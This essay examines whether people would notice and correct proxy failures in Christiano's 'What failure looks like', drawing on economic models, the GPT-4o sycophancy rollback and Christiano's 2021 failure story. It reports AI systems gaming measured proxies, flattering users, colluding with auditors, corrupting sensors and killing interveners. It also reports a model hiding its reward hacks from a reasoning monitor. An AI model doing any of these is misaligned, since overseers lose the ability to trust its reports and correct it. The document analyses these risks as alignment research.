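# Would proxy failures be noticed and corrected? An objection to Part I of Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like"

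## The slow failure that Christiano described

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano published in March 2019, describes what might happen if that effort fails. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought failure would probably look more ordinary than the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI system that catches its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. In Part I, the first half of the post, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer their society. Many readers replied that people would notice this happening and correct it, and much of the argument over Part I has been about whether they could.

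### Proxies

A proxy is something measurable that people pursue in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Schools, for example, use test scores as a proxy for education. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives other examples, such as step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Using a proxy isn't a mistake in itself, because often nobody can measure the goal and the decision has to rest on something. Proxy failure happens when the proxy keeps improving but the goal does not, or gets worse. Economists have a closely related idea, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

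Neth works through a toy case, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. Suppose the true value of a state of the world is $x + y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty. Resources are limited, so the only possible states are those with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and neither quantity below zero. The best possible state has $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

Now suppose nobody can measure beauty, and an optimiser maximises $x$ alone. It starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6. It can raise $x$ to about 3.58 without lowering $y$, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, any further gain in $x$ requires lowering $y$. The process ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, worth 4.25, which is well below the starting value of 6. Somebody who watched only $x$ would have seen steady progress.

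Starting from (2, 2), which is worth 4, the same procedure ends in the same corner but leaves things slightly better than at the start, so the harm isn't automatic. In general, maximising a proxy in the model eventually drives everything the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level, because all the quantities draw on the same limited resources. How much damage this does depends on how low those levels are. The model also includes nobody who notices the decline and changes the proxy, and the dispute over Part I is about what such a person could do.

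### Bob's vote

Christiano uses an example to explain which goals suit machine learning. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Both methods work because the result arrives soon and is easy to observe, and they don't require anyone to understand why a message succeeded.

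Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is a different kind of task, because success depends on whether Alice in office would help create the society Bob wants. That takes years to become clear, if it ever does, and by then much else has happened. Bob's own rating won't show whether the advice was good either, since a skilled persuader can raise the rating too. Christiano claims that for tasks like this, people need to understand what they are doing, and why it should turn out well, before they can know what to learn from the data.

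He lists several more such pairs. Improving a person's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime.

### How the proxies come apart

People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people search a huge number of possible strategies and actions, but only when they can score the results. Institutions that already favor measurable goals will favor them more.

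Tobias Baumann, commenting under the post, asked why AI should make this problem worse. He wrote that people and organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure as well. Christiano answered that machine learning largely means trying things and doing more of what works, or picking the action with the best predicted result. He agreed that AI need not have a comparative advantage at easily measured goals. His claim that AI will worsen the problem is therefore a forecast about machine learning methods, and it would be wrong if developers learned to train systems to pursue what people mean as reliably as what people can score.

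People now strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects their reasoning to become weaker compared with reasoning honed by trial and error, even if people reason as well as they do today. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) reconstructed the mechanism: people design proxies for what they care about, deploy AI systems across society to pursue them, and then give those systems more and more influence. Eventually, AI systems may make all the decisions in law enforcement, for instance.

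Law enforcement is also one of the four examples in *What failure looks like*. A police force is supposed to keep people safe. It can't observe safety directly, so it relies on the number of complaints and how secure residents say they feel. These proxies could work well at first. A capable AI system might improve patrols and investigations, so that crime and complaints fall and residents feel safer because they are safer.

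But complaints can also fall, and residents can feel safer, without any improvement in policing. Residents who never hear about a botched investigation feel as secure as if it hadn't happened, and victims who have learned that complaining is pointless or risky don't file complaints. Once honest improvements become harder to make, a system that searches widely for ways to lower complaints will find these methods. Christiano expects them to take over eventually. The police would then score very well on both proxies while hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens to maintain a false sense of security.

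Police forces have had a milder version of this problem without AI. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures ultimately inform officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, CompStat made cities much safer at first but later led to widespread under-reporting and misreporting of crime. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they may be unreliable. If they are right, the proxy had diverged far from the goal, although crime still fell substantially. The misreporting was eventually discovered, which gives some support to the view that people notice proxy failures.

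The post's other examples follow the same course. Corporations start by delivering value, as measured by profit, then manipulate consumers and capture regulators, and finally turn to extortion and theft. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Legislators optimise for appearing to solve problems, and their laws eventually undermine the public's ability to perceive those problems.

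Christiano expects that for a while people will recognise the failures, improve the proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions. Later, he argues, this repair work becomes too complex for human reasoning and is itself guided by proxies. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense that something is off, and populist movements push for reform without a clear target. Educated people remain divided, partly because incomes really do rise for a time. A state that tries to slow these changes falls behind economically and militarily. By the end, human values are one force among many, and "not even a particularly strong one". Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

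It is less clear than the phrase suggests how bad that would be, and Clarke sets out several possibilities. In the worst, people slowly die out, much as insects do in a world that humans run. In others, life is better than it is today but humanity gets only a small share of what the future could have held, and Clarke thinks Christiano had something like this in mind. Clarke also points to a gap in the argument. In Part I, AI systems don't directly cause human extinction, so the loss is permanent only if society can't get back on course, and the post gives little explanation of why it couldn't.

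### The conditions Christiano set

Christiano attached several conditions to the scenario, some only in the comments. The main one is that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want. When Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, questioned him, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Part I describes how he thinks things probably go if they don't.

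Christiano also assumed that AI is in broad use. If progress is very fast, AI has less time to spread through the economy before the dangerous systems arrive. In that case, he expected something closer to the stereotype he had started from, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Clarke makes the assumption stronger and more explicit by saying that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy.

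The scenario also assumes that the systems mostly avoid overt failures such as killing people. Shulman worried that the post misled readers into thinking that robot armies are never involved. Christiano replied that, for Part I, he didn't consider them a short-term concern. He thought developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, using a method as simple as training them to act in ways likely to lead to videos that human raters find acceptable. Once things have gone badly wrong, those videos still look fine, and a person could see the problem only by engaging with facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension.

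Shulman objected that Christiano had himself written about AI systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most plausible routes to tampering pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise in training. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. His answer relies on people noticing and correcting failures with AI assistance. He was confident that they would catch crude failures this way, but he worried about subtler ones.

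Finally, the slow failure may not take long in calendar time. Christiano expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, an explosive acceleration of technological progress, so the period Part I describes might seem quite brief to an onlooker. He guessed that an outright robot takeover could follow within about a year. He conceded that Part I was misleading on this point, especially in its last sentence about humanity spreading through the stars. Such a short period would make correction less likely, because courts and legislatures often need years to deal with a problem after they have recognised it.

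Part II of the post describes AI systems that come out of training with a tendency to seek influence, behave well as long as that gains them influence, and may turn on people during a crisis from which society can't recover. In Part I, the systems do pursue the measurable goals people gave them, and the damage comes from the difference between those goals and what people wanted. Christiano didn't see a sharp distinction between the two kinds of failure, and he expected them to interact.

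### The objection

The simplest objection to Part I is that when a proxy stops tracking its goal, people who care about the goal will notice and either fix the proxy or shut the system down. Several people have raised it since 2019. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson imagined an AI system that cuts reported crime by making the report forms longer, and said that "humans quickly realize" what it is doing. Shulman thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo things like Facebook's click-maximising manipulation. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, somewhat expected even Part I "to be solved by default", because people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning.

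Shah gave a more general version of this argument to the research group AI Impacts in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He argued that if AI improves gradually, systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that threaten extinction. People would presumably learn from the small failures, he said, rather than just patch the surface problem and redeploy. He was fairly confident that several people would disagree with exactly this second claim.

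In Christiano's scenario, people recognise proxy failures and repair them, but only "for a while". He and his critics disagree about what happens later, when the systems in need of repair have become far more complex.

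## The case that people and competitors would notice and correct

### Small failures before large ones

The argument Shah gave AI Impacts in August 2019 depends on early and late failures having the same cause. If a recommender system that optimizes for clicks and a future system that runs a police force go wrong for the same reason, people who work out why the first failed will be better prepared for the second. Shah guessed, very roughly, a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those worried about the long-term future made no extra effort.

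Shah cited fairness as a precedent for people learning from such failures. Someone noticed that AI systems weren't particularly fair, and a great deal of research on the problem followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to because, in his view, the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

Shah returned to the disagreement he had predicted in *Why AI risk might be solved*, an issue of his Alignment Newsletter. One reader expected researchers to choose what Shah called a "bandaid fix that doesn't scale", citing the history of image generation. Until about 2014, researchers mainly judged an image model by the probability it assigned to real images. Then a new kind of model, the generative adversarial network, produced far more convincing pictures but left out whole classes of images. By the reader's account, researchers switched to measures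 that suited the new models, took a while to realise how badly those models did on the old measure, and then mostly patched the problem with hacks.

Shah replied that researchers behave like this when the results don't immediately matter. Perhaps they just wanted good pictures, in which case the missing classes weren't much of a loss. He would have worried more about a superficial fix that had caused real harm. He expected people to take a problem seriously if it would be very bad and the evidence for it was compelling.

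That standard is harder to meet in Part I than in the cases Shah mostly had in mind. He was thinking of AI systems that work against people, which he thought would have to involve deception, and he would have been very surprised if nobody had caught a system deceiving people before an attempt succeeded. In the interview, he also mentioned that people might slowly cede power, without deception, to systems that do things better than they can, until those systems run the entire economy and people have little say in it. His 90 percent estimate was about AI that works against people, so it doesn't straightforwardly cover this case.

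Small failures may not come first. In an online discussion that same month, a critic of the early-warning argument pointed out that a system may pursue a fairly good proxy and look well aligned while it is weak, then fail once it is capable enough to satisfy the proxy without doing what people intended. The reply was that decision-makers would know this pattern from earlier cases, such as recommender systems that maximised clicks, and would want good reason to think the next system was different. This seems right, but it depends on people learning from early failures to distrust a system that is currently doing well.

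Shah has since become head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he still expected to see problems coming, but he was less optimistic about how easily a company can act on them. A model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Developers can respond to problems in deployment more quickly with filters outside the model, but Shah said that filters won't solve everything. The quick fix is therefore often the more superficial one, even at a company that cares about the problem. He also doubted that AI would speed up governance as much as technical research, partly because people in governance may not want to use it that way.

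### Who pays for a proxy failure

Shah's argument relies on researchers wanting to fix the problem, but another version relies only on companies wanting to avoid losing money. It came up in the discussion of Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). In the scenario under debate, firms train AI systems on measured outcomes and the systems learn to tamper with the measurements. One commenter objected that this requires people and businesses to ignore a problem that others are warning them about, and could see only two ways this could happen.

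A few researchers might raise the alarm and be ignored because everything seems to be going so well. For that to happen, the AI systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly. The commenter thought this would be very hard even for a superhuman system, and expected some of the damage to show and alarm people. Alternatively, everyone might accept that the danger is real, but firms that hold back lose out to firms that don't, and regulation fails to stop the firms that go ahead. Corporate leaders would still have to expect that the tampering won't hurt their own profits, either directly or because a regulator catches it.

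An opponent compared the situation to climate change, where the response has been slow and often token despite decades of solid evidence. The commenter answered that climate change is hard because almost all the harm from carbon emissions falls on people other than the emitter. Using a misaligned AI system seemed to the commenter more like employing someone who works against the company's interests, or using shoddy accounting. Those are serious risks to the firm itself, and companies spend money to avoid them. The commenter was quite unsure whether nearly all the harm from misaligned AI would fall on outsiders, but conceded that the climate comparison would be convincing if it did.

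The self-interest argument is strong where whoever chooses the proxy also suffers when it fails, and much weaker elsewhere. Christiano's examples include both kinds of case. An investor whose advisers deceive him loses his own money, so he has good reason to look for better advisers. A police force that suppresses complaints improves its own figures, while most of the harm falls on the victims. A corporation that manipulates its customers profits from it, so its owners have no financial reason to stop. A competitor could gain by offering those customers an honest alternative, but only if they can tell the difference.

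Firms that do bear the cost may still fix only the visible problem. The opponent imagined AI systems that commit something like accounting fraud. Developers penalise the fraud they catch, the number of known cases falls, and regulators require everyone to use the same training method. Some people complain that the systems have only learned to look honest, but each business has solved the problem it was facing. The opponent compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. The systems in this example pretend to be aligned, which puts it closer to Part II, but a firm can be tempted to treat only the symptom whether or not the system is pretending. In his own reply, Christiano agreed that tampering would probably cost firms something but doubted that this would make them fix its cause.

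### Smarter agents

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, but can't see everything the agent knows and does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what this research has found. Agents have to be worth their pay. Because some of what they know and do is hidden, they can also gain more than the pay needed to hire them, and this extra gain is called an agency rent.

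A small example shows where the rent comes from. Suppose hard work costs a manager the equivalent of 10 dollars. If the owner could watch, 10 dollars would be enough pay. But the owner sees only whether a project succeeds, which happens 80 percent of the time if the manager works hard and 40 percent of the time otherwise, and can't fine the manager for failure. A bonus $b$ for success makes hard work worthwhile only if

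$$0.8b - 10 \ge 0.4b,$$

so the smallest bonus that works is 25 dollars. The manager then expects 20 dollars of pay for 10 dollars' worth of effort. The remaining 10 dollars is agency rent.

Hanson argued that nothing in this kind of model makes a smarter agent worse to hire. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when, for example, more information is hidden, outcomes are noisier, or agents can coordinate more easily, but they haven't found that smarter agents make these problems worse, all else equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people who get twice as much from their agents also lose about twice as much and come out ahead. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains.

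Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing more capable agents, or if all the candidates became more capable. He suspected the child would do better. He allowed that AI might be a special case, but put the burden of argument on those who say it is.

The manager example shows what such an argument might look like. If a more able manager succeeds 90 percent of the time by working hard, and everything else stays the same, the necessary bonus falls to 20 dollars and the rent to 8. This is the sort of result Hanson had in mind. But suppose the manager is instead better at making projects look successful, so that an idle manager now appears to succeed 60 percent of the time, while a hardworking one still succeeds 80 percent of the time. The bonus then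 rises to 50 dollars and the rent to 30. Christiano's police force has this second sort of ability, since it gets better at lowering complaints without improving safety. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Hanson is about whether "all else" stays equal as AI systems become more capable.

Christiano's defenders made a different reply in 2020. They argued that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, and when they asked Christiano, he said he didn't think it did either. In the scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents, which accumulate until the systems have more influence over the future than people do. People might be richer than ever in absolute terms and still hold a shrinking share of that influence. Agency models can estimate how much an agent gains, but they don't cover what it does with the gains. If an employee buys a gun with his wages and later shoots his employer,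 the employer is worse off, but economists wouldn't count the loss as agency rent.

The same defenders questioned how much anyone could learn about AI from the research. They searched extensively and spoke with several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract, and the results can change a lot when the assumptions change. Shah doubted Hanson's claim that losses stay bounded when the agent is perfectly rational. He wrote in *Why AI risk might be solved* that this seemed "crazy" to him, and that he and others had looked for papers showing it but hadn't found many.

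Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that economists built these models to explain real relationships. If the models had failed because they left out unawareness, he argued, economists would have had plenty of opportunity to add it. Economists the defenders had consulted thought such models taught little because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions, but Hanson noted that the same is true of supply and demand. He said that anyone who thinks unawareness would change the models' conclusions should either build a model that shows this or explain why AI differs so much from ordinary cases.

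Hanson's argument still has some force against one reading of Part I, in which better AI makes people steadily poorer. It applies much less to a world where people get richer but lose control. Both sides agreed that the size of the rents matters, since AI systems that earn little or nothing for themselves won't gain much influence this way. Competition might keep rents low, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another skilled worker, but harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise them.

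### Dantzig's diet

The most intuitive support for the objection comes from history. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), by the pseudonymous Grue_Slinky, makes the case with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In the late 1940s, Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems in which both the goal and the limits are linear. It made a wide class of problems solvable for the first time, and Dantzig tried it on his own diet. He collected data carefully and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer, an IBM 701, came up with.

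The resulting diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, ran the program again, and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

Grue_Slinky thought people usually try a new method on everything and quickly notice where it doesn't work. For example, people have mostly used computers for the problems they wanted to solve, though somebody in 1950 might have worried that algorithms would make people forget about love or justice because nobody can calculate them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has written about AI risk, has argued more broadly that people seem to have used more proxies and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, and that things have been getting better.

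Those who replied to Grue_Slinky didn't think the precedent covered the scenario in Part I. One, like Clarke, thought Part I applied only once AI was responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, which has few historical parallels. Another noted that early algorithms only made recommendations. Dantzig could see the vinegar in his recommended diet and choose not to drink it, but a system that acts on its own may do something unexpected before anyone realises.

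The diet is also a less encouraging example of correction than it first appears. Banning vinegar was a superficial fix, and the next run produced another absurd answer. Dantzig could recognise a bad result and do without the program altogether because he already knew roughly what a sensible diet looked like. People who rely on AI for decisions they can't judge themselves won't be able to do either.

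Grue_Slinky also asked why, if Part I was right, there was no particular sign of it by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use. One answer was that the concern about unfair AI systems was such a sign, since nobody can measure fairness directly. Shah had used the same episode to show that people notice and respond. Both uses seem fair, because researchers did notice a goal that the proxies had left out, but companies kept using the systems while the research went on. Another reply cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has argued that social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks change their users to make them more predictable. The commenter added that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, had said the company changed its system some time before. If both men are right, social media is another case in which a proxy failure did real damage before it was corrected.

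### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected a proxy failure in ChatGPT within days. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its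 own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The checks before release gave little warning. OpenAI's automated evaluations, which the company described as a proxy for how useful a model is, generally looked good. So did a trial of the new version with a small number of users, in which the company compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The only contrary evidence came from expert testers, some of whom said after talking to the model that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

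The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints from users that the system was supporting outright delusions and destructive ideas. Former executives and AI experts had also criticised it. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

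The objection predicts much of this. The failure was small compared with anything in Part I, people noticed it almost immediately, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to act. OpenAI also looked for the cause, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good, including on the basis of testers' impressions.

But OpenAI followed its metrics over the concerns of the people who noticed the problem before release. It reversed the decision because the failure was so crude that ordinary users could see it in their own conversations. OpenAI also still had the earlier model and could bring it back in a day. A model only slightly more flattering than the earlier one might have kept its good ratings and drawn few complaints. Users in the trial had preferred the version that OpenAI withdrew, so a rival with a more honest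 chatbot would not necessarily have won them over.

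## Christiano's reply: corrections are guided by proxies too

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because ordinary users could see what was wrong with it. Christiano accepts that people will correct failures like this one. His reply, only a few sentences in *What failure looks like*, is about what happens when people can no longer see the problem for themselves.

### The steps of the argument

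Christiano didn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People correct a failing proxy by understanding it. They work out why the measure has separated from the goal, then improve the measure or ban the abuse.
2. As AI systems run more of society, the whole becomes too complex for people to understand in this way.
3. People then have to make corrections by trial and error, trying many changes and keeping the ones that turn out well.
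4. Trial and error needs some measure of what counts as turning out well.
5. The work of correction therefore pursues a proxy too, though perhaps one measured over a longer period.

Christiano adds that millions of systems pursuing simple goals will eventually oppose large-scale attempts to fix the problem. In his police example, making complaints easier to file would worsen the figures that the police force's AI is trying to improve.

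Trial and error needs a measure almost by definition, but the first three steps are empirical, and each could be wrong. Institutions sometimes correct themselves without anyone understanding the fault, as when a badly run firm goes bankrupt. The claim that society will outgrow human understanding is a forecast, and Shulman and Shah expected AI to help people understand more. Even if the forecast is right, people may not need trial and error. They can hand the repairs to AI if someone solves intent alignment, though Part I assumes that nobody has.

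Christiano also needs to show more than that corrections are guided by proxies, because such corrections may still be good enough. "Nobody finds evidence of fraud within ten years" is a proxy for honesty, but it is much harder to satisfy dishonestly than "nobody reported fraud this week". Reliance on proxies leads to disaster only if AI systems become able to satisfy even the harder proxies dishonestly and people run out of better ones.

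### A society that does notice

Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, imagined how this could happen in a society that handles AI more competently than he expects ours to. Machine learning systems start running factories, shipping, construction and investment, and an enormous boom follows. At first people understand what is happening, but soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment argument by looking at it, so people go by results. They know that companies pay their shareholders, products sell, and cities stay safe in war games.

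People catch the early failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine.

These problems aren't hard to fix. The client trains the adviser with a large penalty for any fraud discovered later. When someone corrects an audit, the factory's AI is scored on the corrected figure, with an added penalty. The army now checks satellite images as well as messages from the city. The systems learn to treat early indicators as signals of what they are scored on, which includes whether anything looks suspicious next year.

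People then build on these fixes. They audit the auditors and monitor the auditors' offices and email for threats. If somebody tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others will show it. When drones start to threaten cities, regulators set up surveillance and bookkeeping that trace each attack to someone who can be held responsible. People don't really understand how the regulations work, but they can tell that nobody is dying.

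By this stage the whole apparatus is optimising to ensure that nobody ever reports trouble. The absence of reports was a good proxy while people understood what the sensors monitored, because almost anything bad would have led to a report. Later, machines build the sensors and the communications links too. A person who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system, and training has shaped that system's judgments to avoid trouble as well.

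Eventually the system for detecting problems fails, and no report shows it. AI systems disable or corrupt the sensors, replace their own training data with images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This ending is more violent than the one in Part I. Until it comes, people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, and experts looking back can't name any event they should have prevented. To build better sensors, people would have had to anticipate new problems by thinking about them, which had always been slow.

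### Why the warnings lose their value

The society in the story also trains AI watchdogs to warn it of danger. For a time the watchdogs can explain why a development is worrying, and people act on the warnings. But a model trained to find alarming stories will always find some, and people gradually lose the ability to tell the real ones from the bogus ones. When they investigate, ordinary AI auditors tell them there is no problem, while more sceptical auditors always say there is one that they can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand.

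Suppose 1 factory in 100 is dangerous, and a watchdog flags 90 percent of the dangerous factories and 5 percent of the harmless ones. A flagged factory then has about a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify an inspection. Now suppose the watchdog has learned to raise whatever alarms people find convincing, and flags 90 percent of the harmless factories too. A flagged factory then has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as any other. The watchdog catches as many dangerous factories as before, but its warnings carry no information. To fix this by penalising false alarms, people would first have to know which alarms were false.

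One reader asked why a rival AI system couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. This is the competitive version of the objection to Part I, and Christiano conceded a good deal to it. The systems in his story compete constantly, he said, but mostly in ordinary ways, like marketing systems working for rival burger chains. If any of them could demonstrate the danger in a way people could understand, people would already have trained it to do so. The takeover therefore has to depend on plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. For example, people might be unable to predict how some new machines will behave and unable to afford the experiment that would show them.

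Christiano called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default expectation. He had also said at the start that, in the story, the alignment problem is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Its world goes from fairly strange to the singularity in about three years, but he thought this could take anywhere from three years to thirty. With more time, he expected people to make much more progress on these problems, partly by using AI. The story shows how a society could correct every failure it can see and still lose control, but Christiano didn't think this was the most likely outcome.

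### Fixing the symptom

The 2021 story is about a whole society, but Christiano made a similar argument about individual firms in 2022. He was answering the commenter who expected firms to stop their AI systems from tampering with measurements because the tampering would cost them money. Christiano replied that in many domains a firm can quickly train a competent model to avoid any problem common enough to affect profits, without fixing the cause.

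A common problem is easy to train away because there are plenty of examples of it. But as in the earlier accounting fraud example, a fall in known incidents doesn't show whether the model has stopped tampering or has only stopped doing it in ways the firm catches.

Christiano thought that firms would probably adopt a real solution if a fairly easy one existed. Otherwise he expected strong pressure to settle for a quick fix. Organisations and teams willing to accept the quick fix would tend to outcompete the rest, and people would tell themselves that somebody else would accept it anyway. If that is right, competition favours superficial corrections, because thorough ones cost more and customers and investors can't see the difference.

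Christiano had some sympathy for the other side and said there was a good chance that things would work out. He also thought that competent, well-organized people could most likely find out by experiment whether a model really refrains from tampering or has merely learned to pass its evaluations. This concession is important because, if a cheap and reliable test existed, regulators could require it and firms could compete on the results. But he worried that people could easily fail to get a clear answer, let alone agree on one.

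Google has since described a small case in which a penalty removed the sign of a problem but not the problem itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task through a shortcut the developer didn't intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

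During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

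This supports one step in Christiano's argument, that penalising the visible sign of a failure can make the sign less reliable. It is weak evidence about whole societies, because the run was small and had no part in any production model, and nobody had chosen the penalty as a correction. At the end, the model still mentioned most of its hacks. Google also discovered the effect because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions, while people in the 2021 story have nothing comparable left to check against. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

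### When corrections are guaranteed to work

Neth's example of happiness and beauty is based on a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved when regular corrections succeed. Their model helps to locate the disagreement. In its general form, it replaces happiness and beauty with a list $s$ of attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ and the cost $C(s)$ both rise with every attribute, and limited resources keep $C(s)$ at or below zero. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

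The main theorem is about how bad things can get when the robot drives omitted attributes down, as in Neth's example. It assumes that for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under that assumption, the robot eventually drives utility below any level one cares to name, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the person includes and however the robot optimises.

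Neth objects that the assumption rules out any utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things get. He proposes assuming only that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. This condition seems to fit policing, since few people would accept a city with no real safety in exchange for excellent complaint figures.

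So far, the proxy has stayed fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person look at the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. For example, a video site might value revenue $r$ and its users' well-being $w$ equally, so that $U = r + w$, with $r^2 + w^2 \le 100$ and neither below zero. The proxy can include only one of the two. The site starts with revenue as its proxy, at $r = 6$ and $w = 8$, so $U = 14$.

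| Revenue | Well-being | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9.5 | 3.12 | 12.62 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Revenue is a good proxy at first because a given amount of resources initially adds more value as revenue than as well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility from a little more of it, divided by the resources that this uses up. Sensitivity is $1/(2r)$ for revenue and $1/(2w)$ for well-being, so the two sensitivities are equal when revenue and well-being are both 7.07. An owner who checks often enough will stop the robot there or switch the proxy to well-being, but one who first checks when revenue has reached 9.5 has already lost more than the robot ever gained.

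Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updates of this kind keep improving things until the most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, but the guarantee depends on four conditions. First, the robot mustn't waste resources, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps increase the proxy. Otherwise, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Second, the person must know which attributes are currently the most sensitive. Third, the robot mustn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. Fourth, it mustn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

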